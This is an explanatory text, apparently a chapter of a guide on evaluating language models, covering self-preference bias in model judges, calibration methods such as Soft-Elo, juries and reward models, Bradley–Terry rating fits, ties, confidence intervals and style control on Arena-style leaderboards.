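Voters can be wrong, so a stricter test uses questions with checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Better problem-solvers were also better judges, and most of their preferences for their own answers were justified, including about 95% of Llama 3 70B's on one set of mathematics problems. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models still preferred them more often than weak models did.

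This design does not work for tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a letter to a landlord. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold judgments", the majority verdict of three unrelated models, as a stand-in for quality. If those three models favor the same things as the judge, though, a preference that people would reject will look justified.

There is a further problem with counting how often a judge picks its own wrong answer. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so it might pick any wrong answer about as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model, against the same opponent. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

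self-preference = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

Repeating four earlier experiments with this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own losing answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points of that were self-preference. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, self-preference accounted for 22.9 of 43.5 points.

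On the same requests, the uncorrected figure for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models falls from 49.8% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 22.3% for the largest (32 billion), while the corrected figure rises from about zero to 11.9 points. The small models seem to have been guessing, and real self-preference appeared only in models good enough to judge.

Tests using pairs of equal quality support the same conclusion. The two responses in each pair have scores so close that the difference should not matter, so an unbiased judge should choose its own response about half the time. Among 20 models tested this way, the more capable ones often showed more bias toward their own responses, including some that were otherwise good at telling better responses from worse ones. Using a stronger judge may therefore reduce mistakes without reducing self-preference.

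For a leaderboard, the cleanest test of whether judges favour their own responses keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge, because any taste that all the judges share then cancels out. Awuni and colleagues had the four open-weight families judge each other's responses in every combination, for 9,312 judgments. Each family's judges favoured its responses by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other families' judges did. The researchers rejected a simpler statistic, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength and so mostly measured quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked each other's answers to medical questions. On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

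These last two studies found self-preference in every family or judge, while Roytburg and colleagues found none in many of their experiments. The studies may partly be measuring different things. Roytburg and colleagues looked only at losing answers, and matched them by result, not by how bad they were. If the replacement answer came from a sibling model, their control would also have removed any preference for the family's style, which Awuni and colleagues set out to measure.

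The direction of the bias is harder to predict than either set of results suggests. In Han and Kim's data, Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models by 17 percentage points and Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19, relative to human voters and to how each judge treated other providers' models. But Haiku was biased against Anthropic's models by 14 points. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models and gave Anthropic's models scores 24.5 points higher than voters did. An evaluator can't assume a judge is neutral just because it comes from a third developer.

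Familiar wording may explain some of the preference. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how probable the text was under each judge model, the family effect shrank by 61%, although they caution that this does not prove a cause. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly, perhaps because the judge could still recognise the ideas.

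For two evenly matched models, a bias of 5 percentage points equals about 35 rating points. That is more than three times the gap between W and X, but only about a third of the gap between W and Y. Self-preference is therefore most likely to mislead when the comparison is between two flagships, especially if one of their developers supplies the judge.

### The Arena-Hard case and a method of calibration

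Changing the judge can substantially change a model's win rate and rank. On Arena-Hard, a model judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes an early version with 500 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. Kargi and Salinas point out that on the Arena-Hard leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini 2.5 ranked second under one judge, with a win rate of 79.0%, and eighth under another, with 49.1%.

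In rating points, this is the difference between leading the baseline by 230 and trailing it by 6. The published margins of error were only ±2 and ±2.5 percentage points because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judge. Self-preference could cause such a gap, but so could different preferences about length or standards of accuracy, and the two win rates alone don't identify the cause.

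Kargi and Salinas propose a correction for another fault in judge-based ratings, which is that they exaggerate the differences between models. They tested eight open-weight judges on 55 models with known human ratings. The judges usually put the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but rated strong models too high and weak ones too low. The average error was between 27.5 and 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

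They trace this to the practice of counting every verdict as a full win. A response that scores 9 against 8 then counts for as much as one that scores 8 against 2. A small but regular advantage can produce a long run of wins, even though people would have split their votes more evenly. The method, Soft-Elo, turns the judge's score difference *s* into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·s))

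β comes from human votes on other models, so a new model needs no human votes of its own. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. With β at 0.5, a half-point difference becomes a 56% preference and a three-point difference becomes 82%. These percentages replace the wins and losses in the Bradley–Terry fit. The average error over the eight judges fell from 45.9 points to 17.9, and the order of the models hardly changed.

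The second part of the method, called *conformal prediction*, adds a margin to cover the judge's remaining disagreement with people. For each model that already has a human rating, the evaluator divides the error of its judge-based rating by that rating's standard error. The evaluator then finds the multiple of the standard error that covers the error for about 90% of these models, and uses the same multiple for the new model. Soft-Elo reduced the typical width of the resulting intervals from 132–261 points to 74–143.

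With one of the better judges, an estimate of 1500 for W would have an interval of about 1461 to 1539. That is enough to rank W above Z (1450) and Y (1400), but not above X (1490). The 90% figure also assumes that the new model resembles the ones used for calibration. If a model has an unusual style, or comes from a developer not represented in the calibration set, its rating might fall outside the interval more often.

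Kargi and Salinas acknowledge that Soft-Elo cannot remove self-preference. It can shrink a judge's preference for Gemini's response from a full win to 56%, but never below 50%. If two judges prefer different responses, they will still disagree after calibration, but less confidently.

### Excluding judges, juries and judge-aware ranking

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to avoid using a model to judge models from its own developer. To compare W with X, an evaluator can use a judge from a third developer. On a full leaderboard, this rule discards a lot of data. In the sample that Han and Kim used, it would have removed 31% to 63% of the battles, depending on the judge. It also would not have prevented Luna from favouring Anthropic's models.

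A *jury* of several judges keeps all the battles and lets the judges' biases partly cancel. How well this works depends on how independent their errors are. If three judges were each wrong 30% of the time, their majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 30% of the time if they always made the same errors.

Real judges lie somewhere in between. If three judges from different providers had been independent, all three would have disagreed with the voter in 3.5% of battles. In Han and Kim's data, they did so in 15.8%. Some of these disagreements must come from voters with unusual opinions, since competent judges would all disagree with such votes. But the majority vote of all five judges ordered 4 of 36 pairs of models differently from the voters, while Haiku and Flash-Lite alone each ordered only 2 differently.

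Other evidence on juries is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human raters better than one large judge did. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chat responses, the majority vote of eight judges matched people less often than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did. A jury seems sensible when nobody knows which judge is best, but once human votes have identified a good judge, adding worse ones can make the verdicts worse.

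Demanding that two judges agree is stricter than taking a majority. Han and Kim tried this on 23 pairs of models for which the voters had a statistically clear favourite. The average share of correct conclusions rose from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, but requiring Luna's agreement left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree brought no gain, because each had only one wrong conclusion and it was the same one.

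The make-up of a jury can also affect which models win. If W's and X's developers each have a judge on the jury and Z's developer has none, those judges may favor their own developers' models over Z. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a jury's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a jury balanced across families.

*Judge-aware ranking* estimates each judge's bias along with the models' ratings, instead of hoping that the biases cancel. A simple version adds one term to the Bradley–Terry model, much like Arena's correction for battles inside direct chats:

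lead of A over B according to judge j = R(A) − R(B) + b(j)·[S(A) − S(B)]

*R* is a model's rating, *S* is 1 if the model and the judge come from the same developer and 0 otherwise, and *b(j)* is judge *j*'s self-preference in rating points. In the earlier example, W led X by 44 points with a judge from W's developer and trailed by 26 with a judge from X's developer. If both judges have the same self-preference, averaging the two results gives W a lead of (44 − 26)/2, or 9 points, close to the true 10.

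This estimate depends on the assumption that the two biases are equal. Without it, W could just as well lead by 30 points, with biases of 14 and 56 points, because two results cannot determine three unknown numbers. Verdicts from an unrelated judge would settle the size of the lead if that judge were neutral, but human votes would be safer.

Even a well-designed fit cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. All five judges in Han and Kim's study rated the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Without human votes, both a judge-aware ranking and a jury would treat these models as weaker. The study included only one model from each company, so the result may not apply to their other models. The result is still a reason to collect some human votes for a model like Z, which comes from outside the large American developers.

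### Reward models trained on human votes

A *reward model* learns from human votes to predict which response people will prefer. Arena trains one on millions of votes and uses it in a system called AutoEval, which rates new models before enough people have voted on them.

AutoEval samples real prompts and responses from Arena's battles, runs the new model on the same prompts, and replaces one of the two original responses with the new model's. The reward model scores each response and converts the difference into a probability, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one, as in Soft-Elo. AutoEval then combines the reward model's votes with people's votes on the other models and fits the ratings in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the resulting rating "AutoEval" on the leaderboard and updates it when enough human votes arrive.

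Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, used it to rate models released after that date, and compared the results with the models' later human ratings. This is a harder test of AutoEval than predicting old votes. The rank correlation was above 0.98, and most of the scores fell well within the margins of error of the human ratings.

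A high rank correlation is easy to achieve when the models differ widely in strength, so the results for pairs are more informative. Among more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their human ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. It should therefore pick the better of W and Y correctly. W and X are 10 points apart, which is at the limit of Arena's results.

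The best general-purpose judges can come close to this. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached a rank correlation of 0.97 with the voters, though across only nine models, while the other three judges reached between 0.22 and 0.78. A reward model writes no responses, so it can't favor its own. But it needs regular retraining, because voters' expectations change and new models differ in subtler ways than old ones.

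A reward model that imitates voters this closely also learns their mistakes. If voters tend to miss a confidently stated error about a drug interaction, AutoEval will probably reward it too, and comparing its scores with later votes from similar people would not reveal the problem. A general-purpose judge instructed to check facts might do better on such a prompt while agreeing less with the voters.

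## Turning votes into win rates and ratings

The simplest summary of a set of votes is each model's raw win rate. It works well when all the models face the same opponents equally often, but can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose a platform has 2,400 votes on the four example models, with no ties, spread unevenly over the six pairs.

| Pair | Battles | Wins for the first model | Wins for the second model |
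|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 1,000 | 514 | 486 |
| W and Z | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| W and Y | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| X and Z | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| X and Y | 100 | 63 | 37 |
| Z and Y | 1,000 | 571 | 429 |

These invented votes match the models' true win rates to the nearest vote, so a good method should recover the true ratings. Z has the highest raw win rate at 54.8%, followed by W at 52.9%, X at 50.4% and Y at 41.8%. But Z is the third-best model, and it lost to W 57 votes to 43. It comes first only because most of its battles were against Y, while most of W's were against X.

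### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating all the models' strengths together, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more. Each model has a positive strength *s*, and

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A model twice as strong as its opponent therefore wins two battles out of three. A rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale:

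rating = 400 · log10(s) + constant

Putting ratings into the first formula gives the usual rule for turning a rating gap into a win rate. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

To fit the model, an evaluator looks for the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. The probability of the whole set of votes is its *likelihood*:

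L = product over all pairs of P(A beats B)^(A's wins) · P(B beats A)^(B's wins)

If all four models were equally strong, every vote would have a probability of one half, and L would be (1/2)^2400. The best-fitting strengths make the same votes about 300 million times as probable.

At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For W, this means

635 = 1,000 · P(W beats X) + 100 · P(W beats Z) + 100 · P(W beats Y)

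There is one such equation for each model, and Zermelo's method solves them by repeated correction. It starts with a strength of 1 for every model and then applies this update:

new s(i) = wins of i / Σ [battles between i and j / (s(i) + s(j))]

In the first round, every model has 1,200 battles and every pair of strengths adds up to 2, so the sum is 600 for each model. W's new strength is 635/600, or 1.058. X gets 1.008, Y 0.837 and Z 1.097. These are the raw win rates doubled, so Z is still first.

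The second round uses the new strengths. W's sum is now

1,000/(1.058 + 1.008) + 100/(1.058 + 1.097) + 100/(1.058 + 0.837) ≈ 583

and its strength rises to 635/583, or 1.089. Z's falls to 1.077, because the calculation now treats its main opponent, Y, as weak. The next table converts the strengths to ratings, with Y fixed at 1400 because only the differences matter.

| Round | W | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
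| Start | 1400 | 1400 | 1400 | 1400 |
| 1 | 1441 | 1432 | 1447 | 1400 |
| 2 | 1453 | 1444 | 1451 | 1400 |
| 3 | 1461 | 1451 | 1451 | 1400 |
| Settled | 1500 | 1491 | 1450 | 1400 |

W takes the lead in the second round, but the ratings take about 30 rounds to settle within a point of the true ones, because only 400 of the 2,400 votes connect W and X with Z and Y. Fang and colleagues describe a rearranged update, published by Newman in 2023, that converges substantially faster in many settings. Both methods have the same target ratings, because the likelihood has a single peak as long as, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

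A new model that has won all its first 20 battles breaks that condition, so it has no finite rating. One remedy is to add a *prior*, an assumption about plausible strengths, to the votes. Fang and colleagues explain that some priors have exactly the same effect as adding a few fictitious battles to the data.

### A strong prediction

Three rating gaps are enough to describe the six win rates in the example. On Arena's November list, 426 gaps have to describe the win rates of 90,951 pairs. The model can use so few gaps only because it makes a strong assumption about how results combine.

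Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so it can only predict that A beats C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69.2% of the time.

If voters preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no three ratings could reproduce all the results. With 100 votes on each pair, the best fit predicts 56.7% for A against B, 56.7% for B against C, and 63.3% for A against C. All three predictions are wrong, but they give each model the correct total number of wins. An evaluator would notice the problem only by comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair.

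### Ties

The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, which are common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ties made up 20.4% of 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons up to September 2024. The slides for its presentation at ICLR 2025 give a figure of over a third, which probably includes "both are bad" votes. Ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 36% of the votes in the 2023 and 2024 battles discussed earlier.

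An evaluator can drop the ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or use a model that predicts them. The *Rao–Kupper model* assumes that a voter calls a tie when the difference they perceive between two answers is below some threshold *t*. If A leads B by *d* rating points, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − t)/400))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + t)/400))

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The *Davidson model* instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the two strengths multiplied together. It leaves the odds of a win against a loss as they are in the Bradley–Terry model.

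Suppose W and Y are compared 100 times, with 54 wins for W, 26 for Y and 20 ties. The four methods give quite different leads for W.

| Treatment of ties | W's lead over Y |
|---|---|
| Each counts as half a win | 100 points |
| Dropped | 127 points |
| Rao–Kupper, with a threshold of 77 points | 105 points |
| Davidson | 127 points |

All four leads come from the same votes, so gaps fitted under different rules can't be compared. Counting ties as half a win is useful for seeing how W does over all prompts, including those where the choice of model makes no difference, while dropping ties is useful for seeing which model voters prefer when they have a preference.

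Ameli and colleagues found that the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which use a single tie parameter for every pair, predicted ties poorly, with errors above 10%. They therefore gave each chat model several tie parameters, so that some pairs could tie more often than others. With twenty per chat model, the Rao–Kupper approach's typical error in the number of ties per pair fell from 103.5 to 16.8 on the votes used for fitting, but only from 67.4 to 66.4 on votes held back for testing, which suggests overfitting. With ten per chat model, the test error fell to 32.1.

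The extra parameters matter less for the order of the chatbots. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of their statistical models and found that the rankings were highly correlated. The top chatbots stayed in similar positions, and the rankings differed mostly lower down the list.

A tie may mean that the models are equally good or that the question was too easy to separate them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of battles from the platform that covered text, search and image-reading models. They predicted each battle from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings either after every battle or only after those with a winner. Ignoring ties in the updates improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the battles being predicted still included ties. Skipping updates for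 the same number of randomly chosen battles made almost no difference.

The gains are small in absolute terms. With an online version of the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy on the search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

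They also found that closeness in rating hardly predicted ties, and they take this as further evidence that ties are a poor sign of equality. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even the Davidson model, in which equal strength makes ties more likely, predicts only a weak link. Fitted to the 100 battles above, it predicts ties 21% of the time between equal models and 18% of the time between models 222 points apart. In the data, ties became slightly rarer only among the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps, which is roughly what one would expect whether or not ties reflect equality.

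If easy questions do cause many of the ties, counting each tie as half a win will make unlike models look more alike on easy prompts. Suppose half of all prompts were so easy that W and Y always tied, while W's win rate on the rest stayed at 64%. W's overall win rate would be 57%, and its lead would shrink from 100 points to 49. The smaller lead fairly reflects how much W's advantage matters to someone with that mix of prompts, but understates it for someone whose prompts are hard.

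Mixing votes with and without ties can also change a model's measured lead. Arena's battles inside direct chats include only votes that pick a winner. If people who would have called a tie between W and Y skip the vote instead, W wins 67.5% of these battles but 64% of the standard ones, counting each tie as half a win. W's lead would then grow as direct chats supplied more of the votes, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

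### Confidence intervals

The fit recovered the true ratings so closely because the invented votes contain almost no random variation. Real votes vary by chance, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off a rating might be as a result. If an evaluator collected new votes and recomputed the interval many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rating.

Until July 2025, Arena computed its intervals by *bootstrapping*. It drew many new datasets at random from the existing votes, fitted ratings to each one and looked at how much the ratings varied. It then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem that approximates the spread directly. Arena reports that the two methods gave very similar intervals and that the formula takes a fraction of the computing time.

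For the 2,400 votes in the example, the same kind of formula gives the following margins.

| Comparison | Fitted lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| W over X | 10 points | ±21 points |
| W over Z | 51 points | ±38 points |
| W over Y | 100 points | ±38 points |

W's lead over X has the smallest margin of error, because that pair had 1,000 battles, but it is the only lead in the table that could be due to chance. The evaluator can be fairly confident that W is better than Z and Y, even with only 100 direct votes on each pair.

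These margins apply to differences between models' ratings. Ameli and colleagues point out that an interval for a single rating is not well defined, since adding the same number to every rating leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. The worked example fixed Y's rating at 1400, so Y's interval would have zero width however few votes Y had. A published interval for one model therefore depends on the reference point the evaluator chose.

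### Arena's rank spread

Since November 2025, Arena has shown two kinds of rank. The *raw rank* is a model's position in order of score. The *rank spread* is the range of positions that are possible given every model's confidence interval. Arena defines its two ends as follows:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

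Suppose the four models have their true ratings, each with a margin of ±6 points.

| Model | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| X | 1484–1496 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Z | 1444–1456 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 1394–1406 | 4 | 4 |

No model's interval lies entirely above W's, so W's best rank is first. X's upper end (1496) is above W's lower end (1494), so W's worst rank is second. The same calculation gives X the same range of ranks, 1–2, and Arena treats the two models as tied.

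But overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. These intervals overlap until the gap between the ratings reaches 12 points, but if the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the difference is only √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. W's lead of 10 points is larger than that, so a direct test of this one pair would conclude that W is better.

The overlap rule is therefore cautious for a single pair chosen in advance, but not for a long leaderboard, where some gaps will look significant by luck. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) corrects for this when building rank intervals from pairwise tests. It compares a model with every other model, requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, and counts how many models are significantly better or worse. For one model among 427, each with a margin of ±6, the strictest step of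 the correction would require a gap of about 17 points. Arena's 12 points is between that and the gap needed for a single pair chosen in advance.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* goes further and builds intervals for all the differences at once. If all the intervals contain the true differences, every ordering the method certifies is correct. This guarantee suits someone who will read the whole list and pick out whichever comparison looks interesting.

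Arena also describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their rating intervals don't. Suppose a fifth model, V, joins the list with a rating of 1480 ± 6. Its interval is 1474–1486, well clear of W's. But V's interval overlaps with X's, so V's best rank is second, and W's worst rank is also second because of X. W and V are therefore tied by Arena's description, despite a 20-point gap that would pass even the stricter test. Ratings and margins are a better basis for comparing two particular models.

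Bootstrapping the ranks themselves can give intervals that are too narrow when models are tied, because small random differences put the tied models in some order in every resampled dataset. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Their own intervals reached 98% even with ties.

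### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how much a rating would vary if similar voters judged the same configurations on the same mix of prompts again. It doesn't cover changes in any of these conditions. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) separates the choice of which sources of uncertainty to include from the choice of how to calculate the interval, because the first choice affects what the result means.

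A change in the prompt mix can easily shift the gap between two models by more than the published margin. In the earlier example, W's lead over Y ranged from 70 points with no hard prompts to 164 with only hard ones. A margin of ±6 around the average rating does not show where a particular user falls in that range.

Neuhof and Benjamini's method can address part of this. It calculates a model's rank interval for each task and uses the spread of those intervals to predict the model's rank on a new task. However, the method needs many tasks. With 95% intervals for only eight tasks, the number of Arena's occupational leaderboards, the highest success rate it could guarantee would be about 73%. It also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is doubtful if a hospital has only law and mathematics leaderboards to use.

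The choice of judge can matter just as much. Gemini 2.5 got very different results on Arena-Hard under two different judges. More prompts would reduce the margin of error under each judge but would not remove the difference between the two results.

Changes in configuration are harder to see because the votes may all be recorded under the same model name. If an update made W 30 points stronger halfway through a month of voting, the fit would give a rating about 15 points above the old version's and 15 points below the new one's. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the interval around that rating without moving it closer to either version's.

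The usual calculation of the margin of error also treats votes as independent, an assumption that Fang and colleagues describe as common in this field. But one person's votes tend to resemble each other, and Arena's most active voters cast a large share of the total. If everyone cast ten votes, with a correlation of 0.1 between each person's votes, the true margin of error would be about 1.4 times the calculated one.

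### Other rating methods on uneven data

Bradley–Terry is not the only way to turn battles into ratings. Elo, which Arena used at first, goes through the battles one at a time and adjusts both models after each:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose Y beats W, which it should do 36% of the time. With K at 32, W loses 20.5 points and Y gains the same number, so this one vote cuts W's lead from 100 points to 59. With K at 4, the lead falls only to 95.

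Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula for win probabilities, and each Elo update is a small step towards a higher Bradley–Terry likelihood. However, Elo ratings keep changing as new votes arrive. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this both a benefit and a drawback, because the ratings adapt when the data change but do not converge to a true value when there is one. Adapting is useful for rating chess players who improve over the years, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve, so its old votes are as informative about its strength as its new ones.

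*Glicko* extends Elo with a measure of uncertainty for each model, so a new model's rating moves faster than an established one's. In the *Markov chain* method, imaginary walkers move from model to model. At each step, a walker picks a random battle and goes to the winner with a fixed probability, such as 80%. The models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared all four methods on two datasets. The Chatbot Arena dataset had 244,978 battles among 57 models, distributed very unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM dataset had 2,858 battles among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

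The researchers took sets of three models in which A usually beat B and B usually beat C, and counted how often the ranking kept that order. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the battles, used it to predict the numbers of wins in the rest, and compared these with the actual numbers using an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
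|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

All four methods predicted wins about equally well on the even dataset. On the uneven one, Bradley–Terry was best at keeping the order but only third at predicting wins. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for small, controlled ones. They advise against Elo despite its high score, because its rankings depended on *K* and on the order of the battles. Even when each run averaged over 10,000 random orders, two runs could rank the same models differently.

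The case against Bradley–Terry on uneven data is less convincing. The researchers attribute its lower score to models with very lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and compare this to the statistical problem of rare events. But GPT-4 Turbo lost about a quarter of these battles, so its losses were not rare. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit also matches each model's total wins in the data used to fit it, so it should not greatly overestimate a model with so many battles. An implementation detail may explain the low score.

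Tang and colleagues reached a different result when they predicted battles one by one. Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the other systems, while Bradley–Terry, TrueSkill (a system built for Xbox games) and a newer version of Glicko were within about half a point of each other. The two studies used different measures and data, so neither settles which method predicts best. Both give reasons to avoid Elo, and the SLAM results suggest that, for an evaluator who can choose the pairs, spreading the battles evenly matters more than the choice of method.

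### What Arena-Rank's reweighting changes

Arena can't spread its battles evenly, so its ranking software, Arena-Rank, uses the reweighting described earlier.

In the table of 2,400 votes, weighting by pair would make each vote between W and Z count ten times as much as a vote between W and X. The ratings would hardly move, with W at 1500, X at 1492, Z at 1450 and Y at 1400. But the margin on W's lead over X would grow from ±21 to about ±36, and the margin on its lead over Y from ±38 to about ±43. These votes follow the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly, so the weights would remove no bias and only reduce precision. Arena saw the same loss of precision on its leaderboards, where the intervals widened and more models were tied.

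Daynauth and colleagues worry that a new model with few battles may rank too high by luck. They tried a weighted fit, but it had a negligible effect on their results. Reweighting doesn't solve the problem because ten votes contain no more information when each counts ten times as much. Glicko handles such a model by tracking its uncertainty. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard shows that uncertainty as a wide interval, which helps only if readers look at it.

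Arena-Rank makes some of these choices easy to check. LMArena says the package runs more than 30 times as fast as the platform's earlier code and works on the public datasets, so an outside analyst can refit the ratings with different rules for ties or weights. However, the package separates the calculation of ratings from the processing of the raw data. An analyst who starts from a published table of votes can test the fit, but not the filters used to select those votes.

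## Separating length, style and tone from substance

Developers train their models to write in different ways. If a user asks why bread goes stale, W might produce 500 tokens with headings, a bulleted list and a cheerful opening, while X gives one plain paragraph of 200 tokens. Voters who choose W may have found its explanation more accurate or more useful, or they may just like longer and friendlier text. A win rate between models from different developers combines votes cast for all these reasons.

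### How much presentation affects verdicts

Longer responses usually win. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on ten chat models that AI agents had trained from the same base model, with Nvidia's own chat version as a reference. The longer response won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between responses of different lengths. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI found that a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

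Those figures exaggerate the effect of length if the better models also write more. *What Wins a Vote?* therefore estimates each model's strength along with the effects of style, using 127,092 French votes. When one response had more bold text than the other by one standard deviation (a typical difference), its odds of winning were 11% higher, or about 18 rating points. The corresponding figures were 8% for length and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. Without the adjustment for model strength, bold text appeared to raise the odds by 29%. Much of that apparent effect came from popular models using more bold text.

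Many model judges favour length even more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer responses 11.3 and 9.9 points more than human annotators did, although two smaller judges favoured them slightly less. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 69% of the time.

A judge might reasonably prefer a longer response because it contains more information. Soumik tested whether judges also prefer length alone, using 50 pairs in which the longer response elaborated on the shorter one without adding any facts. Three judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The same judges picked the longer response 88% to 100% of the time when it was more complete, so they could also recognise a fuller answer.

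### Style control as a regression

In August 2024 Chatbot Arena began publishing ratings adjusted for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, *style control*, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(odds that A beats B) = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁·length + γ₂·lists + γ₃·headers + γ₄·bold

Here β is a model's strength, and one unit of it equals about 174 rating points. Length and the other three features are measured as differences between the two responses. The fit estimates each γ, the effect of a feature on the vote, together with the strengths. If two responses have the same length and formatting, the last four terms are zero and the prediction depends only on the models' strengths.

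The differences are proportional. For a feature *f*, the fit uses

(f(A) − f(B)) / (f(A) + f(B))

and then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation. Scale AI instead uses the plain difference in tokens, which treats the same responses very differently.

| Tokens in A and B | Plain difference | Proportional difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.02 |
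| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |

The French votes give some support to the proportional version. Each additional standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 45% among short responses but by only 6% among long ones. This would be expected if voters notice the ratio between two responses' lengths rather than the difference in tokens.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one response is longer by one standard deviation, the longer response's odds of winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which means a win rate of 56.2%. The extra length is worth 43 rating points, while a typical difference in lists is worth only about 5.

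These coefficients don't measure each feature's separate effect, because longer responses tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The coefficients also vary between platforms. Huang and colleagues used the same four features and got 0.294 for lists in their first round of voting, well above LMSYS's figure even allowing for a wide margin of error. An evaluator with different voters and models should therefore estimate new coefficients instead of using Arena's.

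### How a lead shrinks

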